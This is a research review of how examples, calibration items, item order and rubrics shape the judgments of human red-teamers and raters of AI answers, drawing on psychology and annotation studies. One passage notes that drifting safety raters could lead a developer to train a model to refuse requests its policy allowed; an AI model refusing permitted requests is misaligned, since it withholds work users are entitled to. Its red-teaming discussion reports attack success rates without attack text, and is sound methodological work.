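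All three projects largely missed two areas that mattered to users. Weidinger and colleagues also included real conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. About 44% of these fell into two groups, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images. The same groups contained only about 1% of each red-teaming dataset. Some of this gap is expected, because users may flag an answer that is merely unhelpful, and STAR's red-teamers couldn't upload files. Still, neither open-ended nor detailed instructions led red-teamers to many of the failures users reported.

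The comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions because the projects also differed in their models, participants, pay and dates. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of a controlled experiment.

### Nobody appears to have tested examples on human red-teamers

A controlled experiment would randomly assign red-teamers to different examples, or to none, and compare what they tried. No published study appears to have done this. STAR randomised the targets of attacks, but not worked examples.

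*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work, though it used AI attackers instead of people. It first reviewed 228 red-teaming projects and methods, 38 of them with human attackers. Some of those 38 gave red-teamers detailed worked examples contrasting right and wrong attempts, while others gave none and relied on the red-teamers' judgment.

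For the experiment, they took five sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's. They had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five target models. Another model then judged whether each attack had succeeded.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The examples may not explain this difference, because whether a version had them depended on which of the five original sets it came from, and those sets differed in many other ways.

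An attacker who repeatedly imitates one effective example could have a high success rate while finding only one weakness. The main analysis measured success, so it can't show whether examples made the attacks more alike.

Feffer and colleagues did assign the level of detail directly, and its effect depended on the type of harm. When instructions described a harm to people's autonomy more precisely, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest instructions, 16.0% with the middle level and 22.7% with the most specific. The researchers conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't certify the absence of harms that participants weren't instructed to look for. They also say their simulations can't replace studies of people.

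The claim that worked examples narrow what human red-teamers try is therefore an inference from findings about question writers and laboratory inventors. The inference is reasonable, since red-teamers also have to produce ideas quickly after seeing a few examples. But a red-teamer sees immediately whether an attack has worked, whereas a student drawing a creature gets no such feedback. This feedback could weaken the effect by giving red-teamers a reason to try something else when their imitations keep failing, or strengthen it by giving them a reason to continue when those imitations succeed.

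Suggestions can also widen people's search for attacks. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, observed 11 industry practitioners using a tool that helped them write attacks from the point of view of an invented person. The AI's suggestions encouraged them to explore directions they would not have thought of themselves, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. The study was too small to show how large or common this benefit is. The tool's suggestions also responded to what each person was already writing, whereas a fixed list in the instructions gives everyone the same starting points.

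### Teaching newcomers without giving everyone the same examples

Removing examples altogether would have drawbacks. Newcomers need to know what a finished attack looks like and what counts as success, and a definition may not be enough. Without a definition of harm, reviewers of Anthropic's attacks often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In STAR, some people disagreed because they had read the instructions differently. For instance, they disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules, which a worked example could have settled.

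In the graduate student experiment, Parmar and colleagues report that questions written without examples had more varied wording, but not how many were clear, answerable or relevant to the skill. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the questions were better. A developer who removed examples might get more variety but also more unusable items.

As a compromise, Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping the examples but changing them regularly. The developer starts with a varied pool of examples and adds good new items as workers write them. Each worker sees a different random sample. Workers may still imitate what they see, but they won't all imitate the same examples, so the dataset should be more varied. The animal-sorting experiments give this idea some support, since people who practised on a wider variety of animals relied less on resemblance. However, Parmar and colleagues did not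 test the proposal.

Random sampling isn't enough if the pool is already lopsided. In Quoref, 57% of the questions workers wrote asked for a name. If the designers had drawn 11 examples at random from those questions, about six would have asked for a name, compared with four in the original instructions, so rotation would have made the problem worse. Parmar and colleagues specify that the pool should be diverse, and separately recommend checking for repeated wording during collection. To keep the pool diverse, a developer would probably need to limit how many examples of each kind can enter it.

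Those limits should apply to subjects as well as wording. Marsh and colleagues' results with hostile creatures suggest that even dozens of differently worded example attacks could steer people towards hate speech if most of the examples were about it. STAR offered an optional source of random topics from a public list, which might help, but the paper doesn't report whether it broadened what people tried.

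The developer would do better to give each person a new random sample of examples with each batch of work than to give them only one. If 50 people write most of the attacks, one sample each would leave most of the dataset dependent on 50 samples. With new samples, the old examples may still have some influence for a while, as they did after 23 minutes in the experiment by Smith and colleagues.

Rotation is less suitable for examples that show red-teamers how to rate the results of their attacks. Those examples affect how bad an answer has to be before someone calls it harmful, so red-teamers who see different examples may apply different standards. A developer could rotate the examples for writing attacks and give everyone the same examples for rating the results.

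A growing pool of successful attacks would also expose workers to more disturbing material. Ganguli and colleagues limited this kind of harm by letting people choose topics within their own tolerance, and workers shown a rotating pool would need a similar way to opt out. If many people avoid the same subjects, the developer will have to find willing specialists to cover them.

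## How calibration items and early cases set a rater's standards

Raters must decide what level of quality or severity separates one label from the next. A rubric describes these levels in words, but phrases like "mostly accurate" or "mildly harmful" leave a lot of room for judgment. Raters therefore decide partly by comparing each answer with others they have seen, which on a new project are mainly worked examples and calibration items. An average answer may look good if most of those were poor, or weak if most were excellent.

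Most of the evidence for this comes from people who judge search results, tweets or trainee doctors, and hardly any from raters of AI answers. But both groups have to place items on a scale whose points nobody can define exactly.

### How the mix of items changes a score

In *Category Judgment* (1965), the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the worst and best items they have in mind, and partly by how many of those items it beats. His range-frequency theory combines the two:

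judgment = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank position

Both positions run from 0 to 1. An item's range position is its distance above the worst item, divided by the distance between the worst and the best. Its rank position is the number of items worse than it, divided by the number of other items. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the range position counts.

Suppose three raters score an answer whose true quality is 6 out of 10, and w is 0.5. Each rater has seen a different practice set that includes this answer. Multiplying the judgment by 6 and adding 1 turns it into a score from 1 to 7.

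| Quality of the practice answers | Position in the range | Rank position | Judgment | Score from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.0 |

The first two raters have seen the same worst and best answers, so the 6 is halfway along the range for both. But it is better than four of the five other answers in the first set and only one in the second. If 4 is the lowest acceptable score, the first rater will pass the answer and the second will fail it. So a developer who includes one terrible example and one excellent one can still move the threshold by changing the examples in between.

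The third set is the first one without its excellent answer. The 6 is now the best answer the rater has seen, so it gets the top score. Real raters probably wouldn't go that far, since they have read other good writing and the rubric gives them some idea of what a 7 looks like. But the example shows how much one outstanding answer can affect the scores of the others.

The practice set has less effect on raters who compare two answers. They put both answers on the same scale, so in this theory the better one stays ahead whatever the practice set contained, though the size of its lead can change. An answer of quality 10 beats one of quality 6 by 2.1 points on the first rater's scale and by 3.9 points on the second's. The first rater might call it "slightly better" and the second "much better". This is one way two vendors' raters could come to differ in how strongly they state their preferences,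 as they did in HelpSteer3-Preference. Thresholds also matter when raters mark problems as minor or major, and when red-teamers decide whether an answer was harmful.

### One job with five training mixes

The most direct test of training items comes from a crowdsourcing company. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), Le, Edmonds and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge product search results for an online retailer. Workers labeled each result "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". In a search for an iPhone, for example, an iPhone was "Matching" and an iPhone case was "Not Matching".

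The researchers gave 255 people the same instructions and pay but randomly assigned them to one of five sets of training items. "Not Matching" was the correct answer for 8% of the items in one set and 84% in another. Workers first had to complete 20 training items and received an explanation for each mistake. Those who passed went on to the real work, where about 83% of the results were "Not Matching".

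In the table, recall is the share of true "Not Matching" results that workers labelled correctly, and precision is the share of their "Not Matching" labels that were right. Both are averages across individual workers.

| "Not Matching" share of training items | Workers who passed, out of those who trained | Recall | Precision | Accuracy on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 of 26 | 0.704 | 0.909 | 69.0% |
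| 23% | 18 of 25 | 0.714 | 0.895 | 70.8% |
| 47% | 25 of 27 | 0.774 | 0.930 | 74.9% |
| 56% | 37 of 50 | 0.800 | 0.917 | 76.3% |
| 84% | 17 of 21 | 0.828 | 0.915 | 79.0% |

Workers who saw more "Not Matching" items in training caught more of them later. Their overall accuracy was also higher, and it was highest when the training mix resembled the real one. Based on these figures alone, a developer might decide to copy the real proportions into the training set.

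The best training mix is different when accuracy is measured by majority vote. The researchers collected five judgments per result and took the most common label. These combined labels were most accurate, at 87.67%, after training with the nearly even mix of "Matching" and "Not Matching" items. Training with the mix closest to the real data gave 85% accuracy, only about two points above the 82.67% that someone would have scored by labelling everything "Not Matching".

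A likely explanation is that voting can't cancel errors that workers share. Workers who had all learned to expect "Not Matching" would tend to miss the same exceptions. Le and colleagues say that workers quickly notice when one answer dominates and tend to choose it from then on.

The rise in recall is weaker evidence of a moved threshold than it appears. If workers had become readier to say "Not Matching", they should also have said it more often about results that deserved another label. Judging from the averages, they did so for roughly 34%, 40%, 28%, 35% and 37% of those results, going down the table, which is not a steady increase. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Workers in the last group saw many more "Not Matching" results and got an explanation each time they misjudged one, so they may have come to understand the label better.

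The groups were also small, with 17 to 37 people passing the training in each. Pass rates varied from 72% to 93%, so screening may have left different kinds of people in different groups. The researchers couldn't change one label's share without changing others, and "Off Topic" items made up 19% of one training set and 3% of another. Some workers may have done earlier versions of the job, in which about 80% of the items were "Matching".

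The experiment can't show whether the training had a lasting effect, because the training continued while the researchers measured the workers' labels. For every 20 results they judged, workers also got five gold items with feedback from the same training data, so they were still learning its mix. Many rating projects work this way, so the result is useful to a developer who wants to know how an unbalanced set of gold items affects raters while it's in use.

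### Contrast with the early items

Early items can affect a rater's later judgments even without feedback. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) had 82 people use a four-level scale to rate documents' relevance to a search topic. Each topic had 48 documents. The first 20 were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and the remaining 28 were the same for everyone.

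People who started with documents of low relevance gave the later documents higher scores than the other groups did. This is a contrast effect, in which ratings shift away from items seen earlier, and range-frequency theory predicts it. After 20 irrelevant documents, a somewhat relevant one is more relevant than nearly everything the person has seen.

The documents around an item can have a sizeable effect on how people judge it. In a laboratory study, Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, varied how the surrounding documents were chosen. People judged the same documents relevant 42% of the time when software picked surrounding documents that it scored as likely to be relevant, and 54% of the time when it picked them at random or picked ones it was unsure about.

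Professional experience doesn't prevent early cases from shifting a rater's standards. In *Effect of Exposure to Good vs Poor Medical Trainee Performance on Attending Physician Ratings of Subsequent Performances*, Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 41 senior doctors to watch videos of trainees who performed either well or badly with patients. All the doctors then rated the same borderline performances on a six-point scale. Those who had seen good trainees gave an average rating of 2.7 and placed 55% of the borderline performances in the failing range, compared with 3.4 and 24% for those who had seen poor trainees.

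These doctors assess trainees as part of their job, and the researchers asked them to judge against the standard expected at that stage of training. They therefore resemble expert raters more closely than students judging unfamiliar search topics do. Their ratings also suggest that hiring people with relevant degrees, as many developers now do, won't by itself keep standards steady.

### The pull of the previous item

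Another search experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) took 400 Bing queries and chose three documents at random for each, one of which was the target. They had 220 professional assessors rate documents as "Bad", "Good" or "Perfect". Some assessors judged only the target, while others judged one of the other two documents first.

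Assessors who had just rated a document "Good" were most likely to rate a relevant target "Good" too, and the same was true of "Perfect". This pull towards an earlier item is called assimilation. After a "Bad" document the effect reversed, and assessors were less likely to rate the target "Bad" than people who had judged it alone.

Shokouhi and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with Scholer's because the two experiments tested different influences. Twenty early documents can change what a person expects from the whole collection, and so where they draw the line between labels. One document is too little evidence to do that, but it may lead the person to expect the next document to be similar, so that the same label comes to mind first.

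Contrast with the early examples and assimilation to the previous item could operate together. A rater who has seen mostly excellent answers might hold new ones to a high standard but still rate an answer slightly higher when it follows a good one. Which effect is stronger would depend on how many items the rater has seen, how similar they are, and how uncertain the rater is about the current one. This explanation fits the experiments, but nobody has tested it by varying the early set and the previous item separately in the same group of raters.

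It also leaves out the result for "Bad" documents, where a single item was enough to produce contrast. Shokouhi and colleagues point out that "Good" and "Perfect" documents are both relevant, so they resemble each other more than either resembles a "Bad" one. Perhaps people assimilate similar items and contrast very different ones, but the researchers leave the question open.

Part of the assimilation may come from differences in how generous assessors are. The researchers grouped targets by the label that assessors had given the previous document. Someone who readily says "Good" will tend to say it about both documents, even if the first has no influence on the second. The researchers also compared these labels with judgments of the same targets by people who saw no earlier document, which rules out differences in the targets as the cause, but not differences in the assessors. To separate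 the assessors' generosity from the influence of the earlier document, they would need to sort the earlier documents by other people's quality ratings.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for links between neighbouring labels in three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence that a low-quality item could raise or lower the next item's score. A developer therefore can't correct for order with one fixed adjustment, such as subtracting half a point after every poor answer.

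Real medical exams give some support to the idea that several earlier items influence a rater more than one does. Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, analysed scores from a British clinical assessment and from interviews at a Canadian medical school. Candidates tended to score lower when they followed stronger candidates. Their scores were more closely related to the average of the previous three candidates' scores than to the last candidate's score alone, and on some occasions this relationship explained up to 11% of the variation. These were high-stakes exams with written descriptions of what each score meant, so a good rubric apparently reduces contrast effects but doesn't eliminate them.

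Model judges show similar effects. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2, on batches of passages that began with either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. The models generally scored the same later passages lower after a relevant start, although LLaMa2-70B did the reverse in the longest batches. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that telling models to take on a personality reduced the effect in some cases. More recent models are also sensitive to how items are grouped. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets. Presenting six tweets at once instead of one lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and raised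 the share labelled hate speech in three models while lowering it in four. Judging items one at a time removes the influence of neighbouring items on a model, which sees earlier items only if the developer includes them in the prompt, but human raters can't forget earlier answers so easily.

### Categories that widen as cases become rare

A rater's standard can also move when the mix of production items changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. In their first experiment, people saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Blue dots made up half of the first 200. Their share then fell steadily to 6% for one group and stayed the same for the other.

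As blue dots became rarer, people began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, and even when they told people to stay consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening. When clearly unethical proposals for scientific studies became rare, people reviewing the proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

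Ethics reviews are fairly similar to safety rating, and the finding suggests a problem for any project that uses raters to measure progress. As a model becomes safer, its raters will see fewer seriously harmful answers. If they start to count milder ones as harmful, the measured rate of harm will fall more slowly than the real one, and raters may reject answers they would have accepted months earlier. The developer might then train the model to refuse requests that its original policy allowed. Nobody has shown this happening to safety raters, who usually have detailed policies and regular feedback to keep their standards steady. A developer could check for it by having raters label the same borderline answers at intervals and seeing whether the labels change.

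Calibration sets can create the same problem on the first day. Designers often give new raters a balanced set so that they can practice every label. In *SafeTutors*, for instance, each risk category came with one safe, one unsafe and one borderline example. If unsafe answers are much rarer in production, raters go from a set where a third of the answers are unsafe to work where almost none are. Levari's results suggest that their idea of "unsafe" may widen as they settle in. Matching the practice set to production would avoid the sudden change, but in the experiment by Le and colleagues, the matched mix gave worse majority votes than the balanced one.

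The order of questions can shift a rater's threshold even when the items and their mix stay the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which people decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. People labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. The 2023 paper also shows that task layout affects the classifiers trained on the labels.

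One plausible reason is that raters asked about offensive language first have already registered their disapproval of a rude tweet and can keep "hate speech" for worse ones, while those asked about hate speech first may use that label for anything they object to. The gap of about seven points is large for a choice a designer might make without thinking. Practice on one layout therefore can't fully prepare a rater for another, so calibration items should use the same screen and question order as the production task.

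### How long early items matter

Under range-frequency theory alone, early items lose their influence fairly quickly. Suppose the first two raters in the worked example, who scored the same answer 4.9 and 3.1, both go on to rate the same 54 answers, all between 2 and 10 in quality, and remember every answer equally well. The first rater has still seen three more answers worse than the one they both scored than the second rater has, but that is now three out of 59 instead of three out of five. The gap between their scores shrinks from 1.8 points to about 0.15.

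Raters don't actually remember every item equally well. They may remember the worked examples better than any production item, because the examples came with explanations and raters had to learn them to qualify. An extreme example could also influence raters for longer than an ordinary one, since a perfect answer marks the top of the range for as long as they remember it, however many average answers follow. The theory doesn't cover which items people remember, so only experiments can show how quickly the influence fades.

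Scholer's experiment comes closest, but it doesn't establish that the effect had disappeared by the end of the session. The researchers concluded that people "can re-calibrate" their internal sense of relevance "as they encounter documents with more diverse relevance scores", which suggests that the effect fades. But the group that began with low-relevance documents still gave higher average scores across the 28 common documents. At the last document, the first 20 still made up 42% of everything a person had judged on the topic, so range-frequency theory would also predict that the effect shrinks by the end but doesn't reach zero.

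To look for change over time, the researchers repeated the first three common documents at the end, 25 places later. If the early documents had lost their influence, people who started with poor documents should have scored the repeats lower than before, and people who started with good ones should have scored them higher. They found no statistically significant differences. But people gave a repeated document the same rating only about 52% of the time, and with that much noise, three documents are too few to show whether the effect fades or lasts.

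Older experiments had mixed results. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes a 2004 study by Huang and Wang in which people judged between 5 and 75 printed documents in different orders. Order affected the ratings in the intermediate-sized sets, but not in sets of 5 or 75. This could mean that early documents stop mattering in a long session. But Huang and Wang suspected that people given 75 documents were too tired to judge carefully, which would hide any influence the early documents still had.

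Sakai and colleagues also describe a 1988 experiment in which people hesitated to use the ends of a seven-point scale for the first documents, apparently to leave room for better or worse ones later. A new rater who does this on a calibration set will seem to misjudge the best and worst early items, even if they understand the criteria. Feedback might then teach the rater to use extreme scores sooner, when they only needed to see the full range of items first.

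Sakai and colleagues collected 259,000 relevance labels, half from assessors who saw the most promising documents first and half from assessors who saw documents in random order. Each assessor worked through more than 50 topics over two months, with about 200 documents per topic. The order made no practical difference to how much assessors agreed with one another or how long they took per document, but those who saw promising documents first were more inclined to favour the ones that many search engines had ranked highly. What assessors accept can therefore change even when their level of agreement does not. The scale had only three levels of relevance and assessors could go back and correct earlier labels, which may have limited order effects.

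*On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller follow-up that used new topics and documents and compared hired assessors with the researchers, who had written the topics. Based on this follow-up, the paper concludes that how well assessors are trained and motivated may matter more than the order of the documents. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from careful training than from perfecting the order of every batch.

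The dot experiment is evidence that early items don't have a permanent effect. People spent their first 200 trials with an even mix of blue and purple dots, but their standard for blue still shifted to follow the recent mix when blue dots became rare. In the medical exams, recent candidates also continued to affect scores after examiners had judged several people. Early items may lose influence mainly because later ones replace them, in which case a rater's standard never becomes fixed.

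Ratings change over months for many reasons. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had two people rate the subjectivity of 250 texts on a scale from 0 to 100, then rate the same texts again four months later. The correlation between the first and second ratings was only 0.58 for one person and 0.42 for the other. One of them said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective, which describes a contrast effect. But the researchers had mostly chosen texts on which people had strongly disagreed the first time, so some large changes were likely. They also didn't vary what people saw first.

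*Consistency is Key* (2023) likewise found that people contradicted their own earlier labels in four language tasks. Because people are this inconsistent anyway, retesting a single group of raters after a month can't show that onboarding had a lasting effect. Showing that would require training groups on different early items and finding that their ratings still differ later.

None of the experiments on early items compared groups of participants on a later day. They show effects on the next item, across a few dozen documents, or over a session of up to 1,000 quick judgments. Le and colleagues measured workers who were still receiving training items. There is good evidence that early items can shift a rater's threshold within a session, but no direct evidence that the shift lasts a day or a month.

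The shift in a rater's standards could outlast the memory of the original items, because developers often reinforce it every day with gold items drawn from the same unbalanced set, or with worked examples that stay open beside the task. The examples' influence may fade overnight, but this matters little if the rater sees them again at the start of each session.

Treating raters' first real judgments as provisional is a sensible precaution. In a 2017 search evaluation, assessors had an initial period to learn about each topic, during which they could change their early labels. A rating project could let raters revise their labels after the first batch, once they have seen a realistic spread of answers. It could also include good, poor and middling answers near the start of the practice set, in a different random order for each newcomer. The order would still affect raters' initial standards,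 but the effect would vary from person to person, so combining their labels would remove much of it.

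## What rubrics and practice with feedback teach raters to do

Developers can set raters' standards by writing a rubric and correcting raters' practice answers until they apply it. Experiments suggest that people learn to follow rules taught this way, sometimes in about half an hour. Whether their ratings become more useful depends on the rule and on what it leaves out.

### Teaching people to compare routes by a rule

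In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to learn different rules for making the same comparisons. In each comparison, participants chose the better of two short routes taken by a van on a grid. They had already learned how the van gains and loses points, so the researchers knew which route each rule favoured.

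One rule, called partial return, adds up the points the van earns along the route shown. The other, called regret, measures how many points the van has lost through its choices compared with the best possible driving, taking into account what it could still earn later.

In an invented example, a van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for each coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. Each coin can be collected only once. On one route, the van drives away from the destination for three moves and collects two coins, while on the other it drives straight towards the destination for three moves and collects none.

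| Route | Points so far | Moves left | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | −1 | 8 | 41 | 4 |
| Direct | −3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |

Someone judging by partial return would choose the coins, because −1 is better than −3. Someone judging by regret would choose the direct route, because it hasn't lowered the best total score the van can reach.

The difference matters because developers have to assume a rule when they turn raters' choices into rewards, and most methods assume partial return. If a rater chooses the direct route because it gets the van to its destination sooner, an algorithm that assumes partial return can fit that choice only by treating coins as bad.

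Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this difference mostly disappears in current language model training, where raters usually compare complete answers. It would matter more if raters had to judge part of a long task, such as an AI agent's first hour of work on a program.

The training resembled onboarding for AI raters. Participants learned to calculate the score for their rule, which had a plain name such as "score so far". They judged six pairs without guidance and studied a worked example. They then judged twelve more pairs, learning after each one whether they were right and why. Halfway through those twelve, the researchers warned them against using the other rule. A control group learned the game but neither rule.

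The ten people in each group then judged 50 pairs without feedback. In a follow-up experiment with groups of the same size, participants learned a rule on the van game, then judged routes in a different game with a spaceship and new point values. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

| Rule | Game judged | Control group | People taught the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Van | 53.7% | 75.5% |
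| Regret | Van | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Partial return | Spaceship | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Regret | Spaceship | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training moved people's choices towards both rules in the original game, but only partial return carried over to the new one.

People followed the partial return rule even though they had doubts about it. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the route with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People taught the regret rule averaged 6.3 when asked about theirs. A developer can therefore teach raters to apply a standard they don't fully share, and won't be able to detect their doubts from the labels alone.

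### Why one rule carried over and the other didn't

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were too tired to apply regret in the new game after learning both the rule and a second set of point values. Regret takes more effort because it involves imagining the best route from wherever the vehicle stops. In the follow-up, people taught regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those taught partial return. The regret group also felt less able to work out their rule's score.

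But 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so the difficulty of the calculation may have mattered more than tiredness. The control group already chose in line with regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it, but they haven't tested this.

When raters followed a rule more closely, the rewards learned from their choices were not always better. The researchers used each group's choices to learn a reward for each kind of move, then checked whether a vehicle maximising those rewards would drive nearly as well as possible. In the van game, regret training led to good driving more often, but partial return training did not.

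They attribute this at least partly to missing data. An algorithm that assumes partial return needs pairs in which only one route reaches the destination, and the randomly generated routes produced too few. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. Raters who apply a rule well can't make up for the absence of these comparisons if the developer doesn't include them.

In the spaceship game, both kinds of training led to better rewards, even though regret training hadn't brought people's choices closer to the rule. This result is hard to interpret because so few people took part, and the researchers judged the improvement from graphs instead of testing its statistical significance.

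### How much did the training itself contribute?

The groups differed in the questions they answered as well as in their training. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while people taught partial return answered a question about which path had the highest score so far. Because every question included the rule, these raters could apply it without having absorbed it.

The question alone can have a sizeable effect. In a separate experiment with nine people per group and no training in either rule, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised the match with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%. That is about half the gain in the van game, where people had both training and a more explicit question. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not increase the match with regret.

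People also respond to information on the screen. When the researchers displayed each route's partial return without telling people to use it, the match between people's choices and that rule rose from 48.6% to 75.3%. Displaying regret similarly increased the match with regret. These groups had about 40 people each, so this is some of the study's strongest evidence. A developer who displays a word count or an automated quality score beside an answer could unintentionally teach raters to use it.

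Uneven exclusions make the training results less certain. The researchers removed and replaced people who misunderstood the game or failed an attention check. They removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the game, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the results compare only the people who passed.

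The researchers also tested people right after teaching them, so the experiments show that people can learn a rule and sometimes apply it to unfamiliar material, but not that they would still follow it the next day.

### Warning raters about errors can create new ones

Psychologists have studied similar problems in workplaces for decades. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* notes that, in many earlier comparisons, changing the form managers used to rate employees had achieved little, despite early hopes that better forms would make the ratings more accurate.

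Another approach, called rater error training, teaches raters to avoid suspicious patterns in their scores. One pattern is leniency, or giving nearly everyone high marks. Another is halo, where a good impression of someone in one area raises their scores in every other area.

In a 1980 experiment by the psychologists Bernardin and Pence, people who received this training gave lower scores and varied them more between areas, but their ratings became less accurate.

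This can happen because similar scores are sometimes correct. Some employees are good at everything, and a manager who has learned to distrust similar scores may mark them down in one area just to create variety. The purpose of the training was also easy to guess, so some participants may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

AI developers could make the same mistake when they warn raters about length. A rater who hears that people are too easily impressed by long answers may start choosing short ones, even when they leave out something important. In the formula for cues and weights, the warning would have changed the weight on length from positive to negative, when the developer wanted zero. A safer lesson would use pairs in which the longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse, and explain why in each case.

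### Teaching a shared standard works better

*Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) recounts that Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative in 1981 because error training had produced inconsistent results. It teaches raters what different levels of performance look like in each area. Raters typically study examples, score practice performances and then learn how experts scored the same ones. OpenAI's summarisation team trained its raters in much the same way.

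Two reviews found that frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training and found that this one improved accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, found a gain of about 0.5, which would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. The later estimate is probably the better guide because it draws on more than four times as many studies.

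Some of the benefit of training may come from practice. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the parts of frame-of-reference training, notes that earlier studies often lacked rigorous control groups, so it was easier for them to show an improvement. Even compared with a better-designed control group, repeatedly scoring practice examples improved accuracy. A developer who has to shorten onboarding should therefore be wary of cutting the practice and keeping the lecture.

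Frame-of-reference training doesn't always have a detectable effect. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training didn't significantly change how the assessment tools performed. A study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, but it is a reason not to assume that the average result will apply to every group of experts.

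*The Development of Training Programs* found that raters agreed more with one another when their training matched the rating form they used. A developer who switches from scores to comparisons may therefore need to retrain raters, even if the criteria stay the same.

These studies usually measure accuracy by how closely ratings match experts' ratings. They show that people can learn the experts' standard, which is useful only if that standard is good. The task also differs, because people who rate AI output more often compare two pieces of text than score a person's performance in several areas. The results support practice with explained examples as a teaching method, but a developer can't use them to predict how large the benefit will be.

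### When a rubric leaves out the deciding criterion

Developers increasingly use models to write rubrics, so a model may now determine which qualities raters look for. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a rubric's source matters. They asked two experienced annotators to pick the better answer in each of 100 random pairs of AI answers from their benchmark, using rubrics written by human experts or by Google's Gemini. They also had Gemini judge the pairs with both kinds of rubric.

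| Judge | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Someone guessing at random would score 50%, so the people using Gemini's rubrics did only slightly better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing benchmarks and measured accuracy as agreement with the human preference label for each pair. The 92% therefore shows that the human-written rubrics captured what people had preferred, but not that those people were right. Human experts may also share assumptions with the people who supplied the labels, which would favour the experts' rubrics.

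The experts wrote their criteria from the user's instruction alone, without seeing either answer or knowing which had won. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts and removed anything ambiguous or unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult by looking for pairs with complex instructions, reasoning mistakes or misleading appearances, such as a rejected answer at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. The gap between the two kinds of rubric might be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer is more obvious.

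The human study also had no condition without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's rubrics misled people or just failed to help them. The tests of model judges give a partial answer. On the full set of 1,147 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash's own rubrics barely helped it. It was right 56.4% of the time without a rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with a human-written one.

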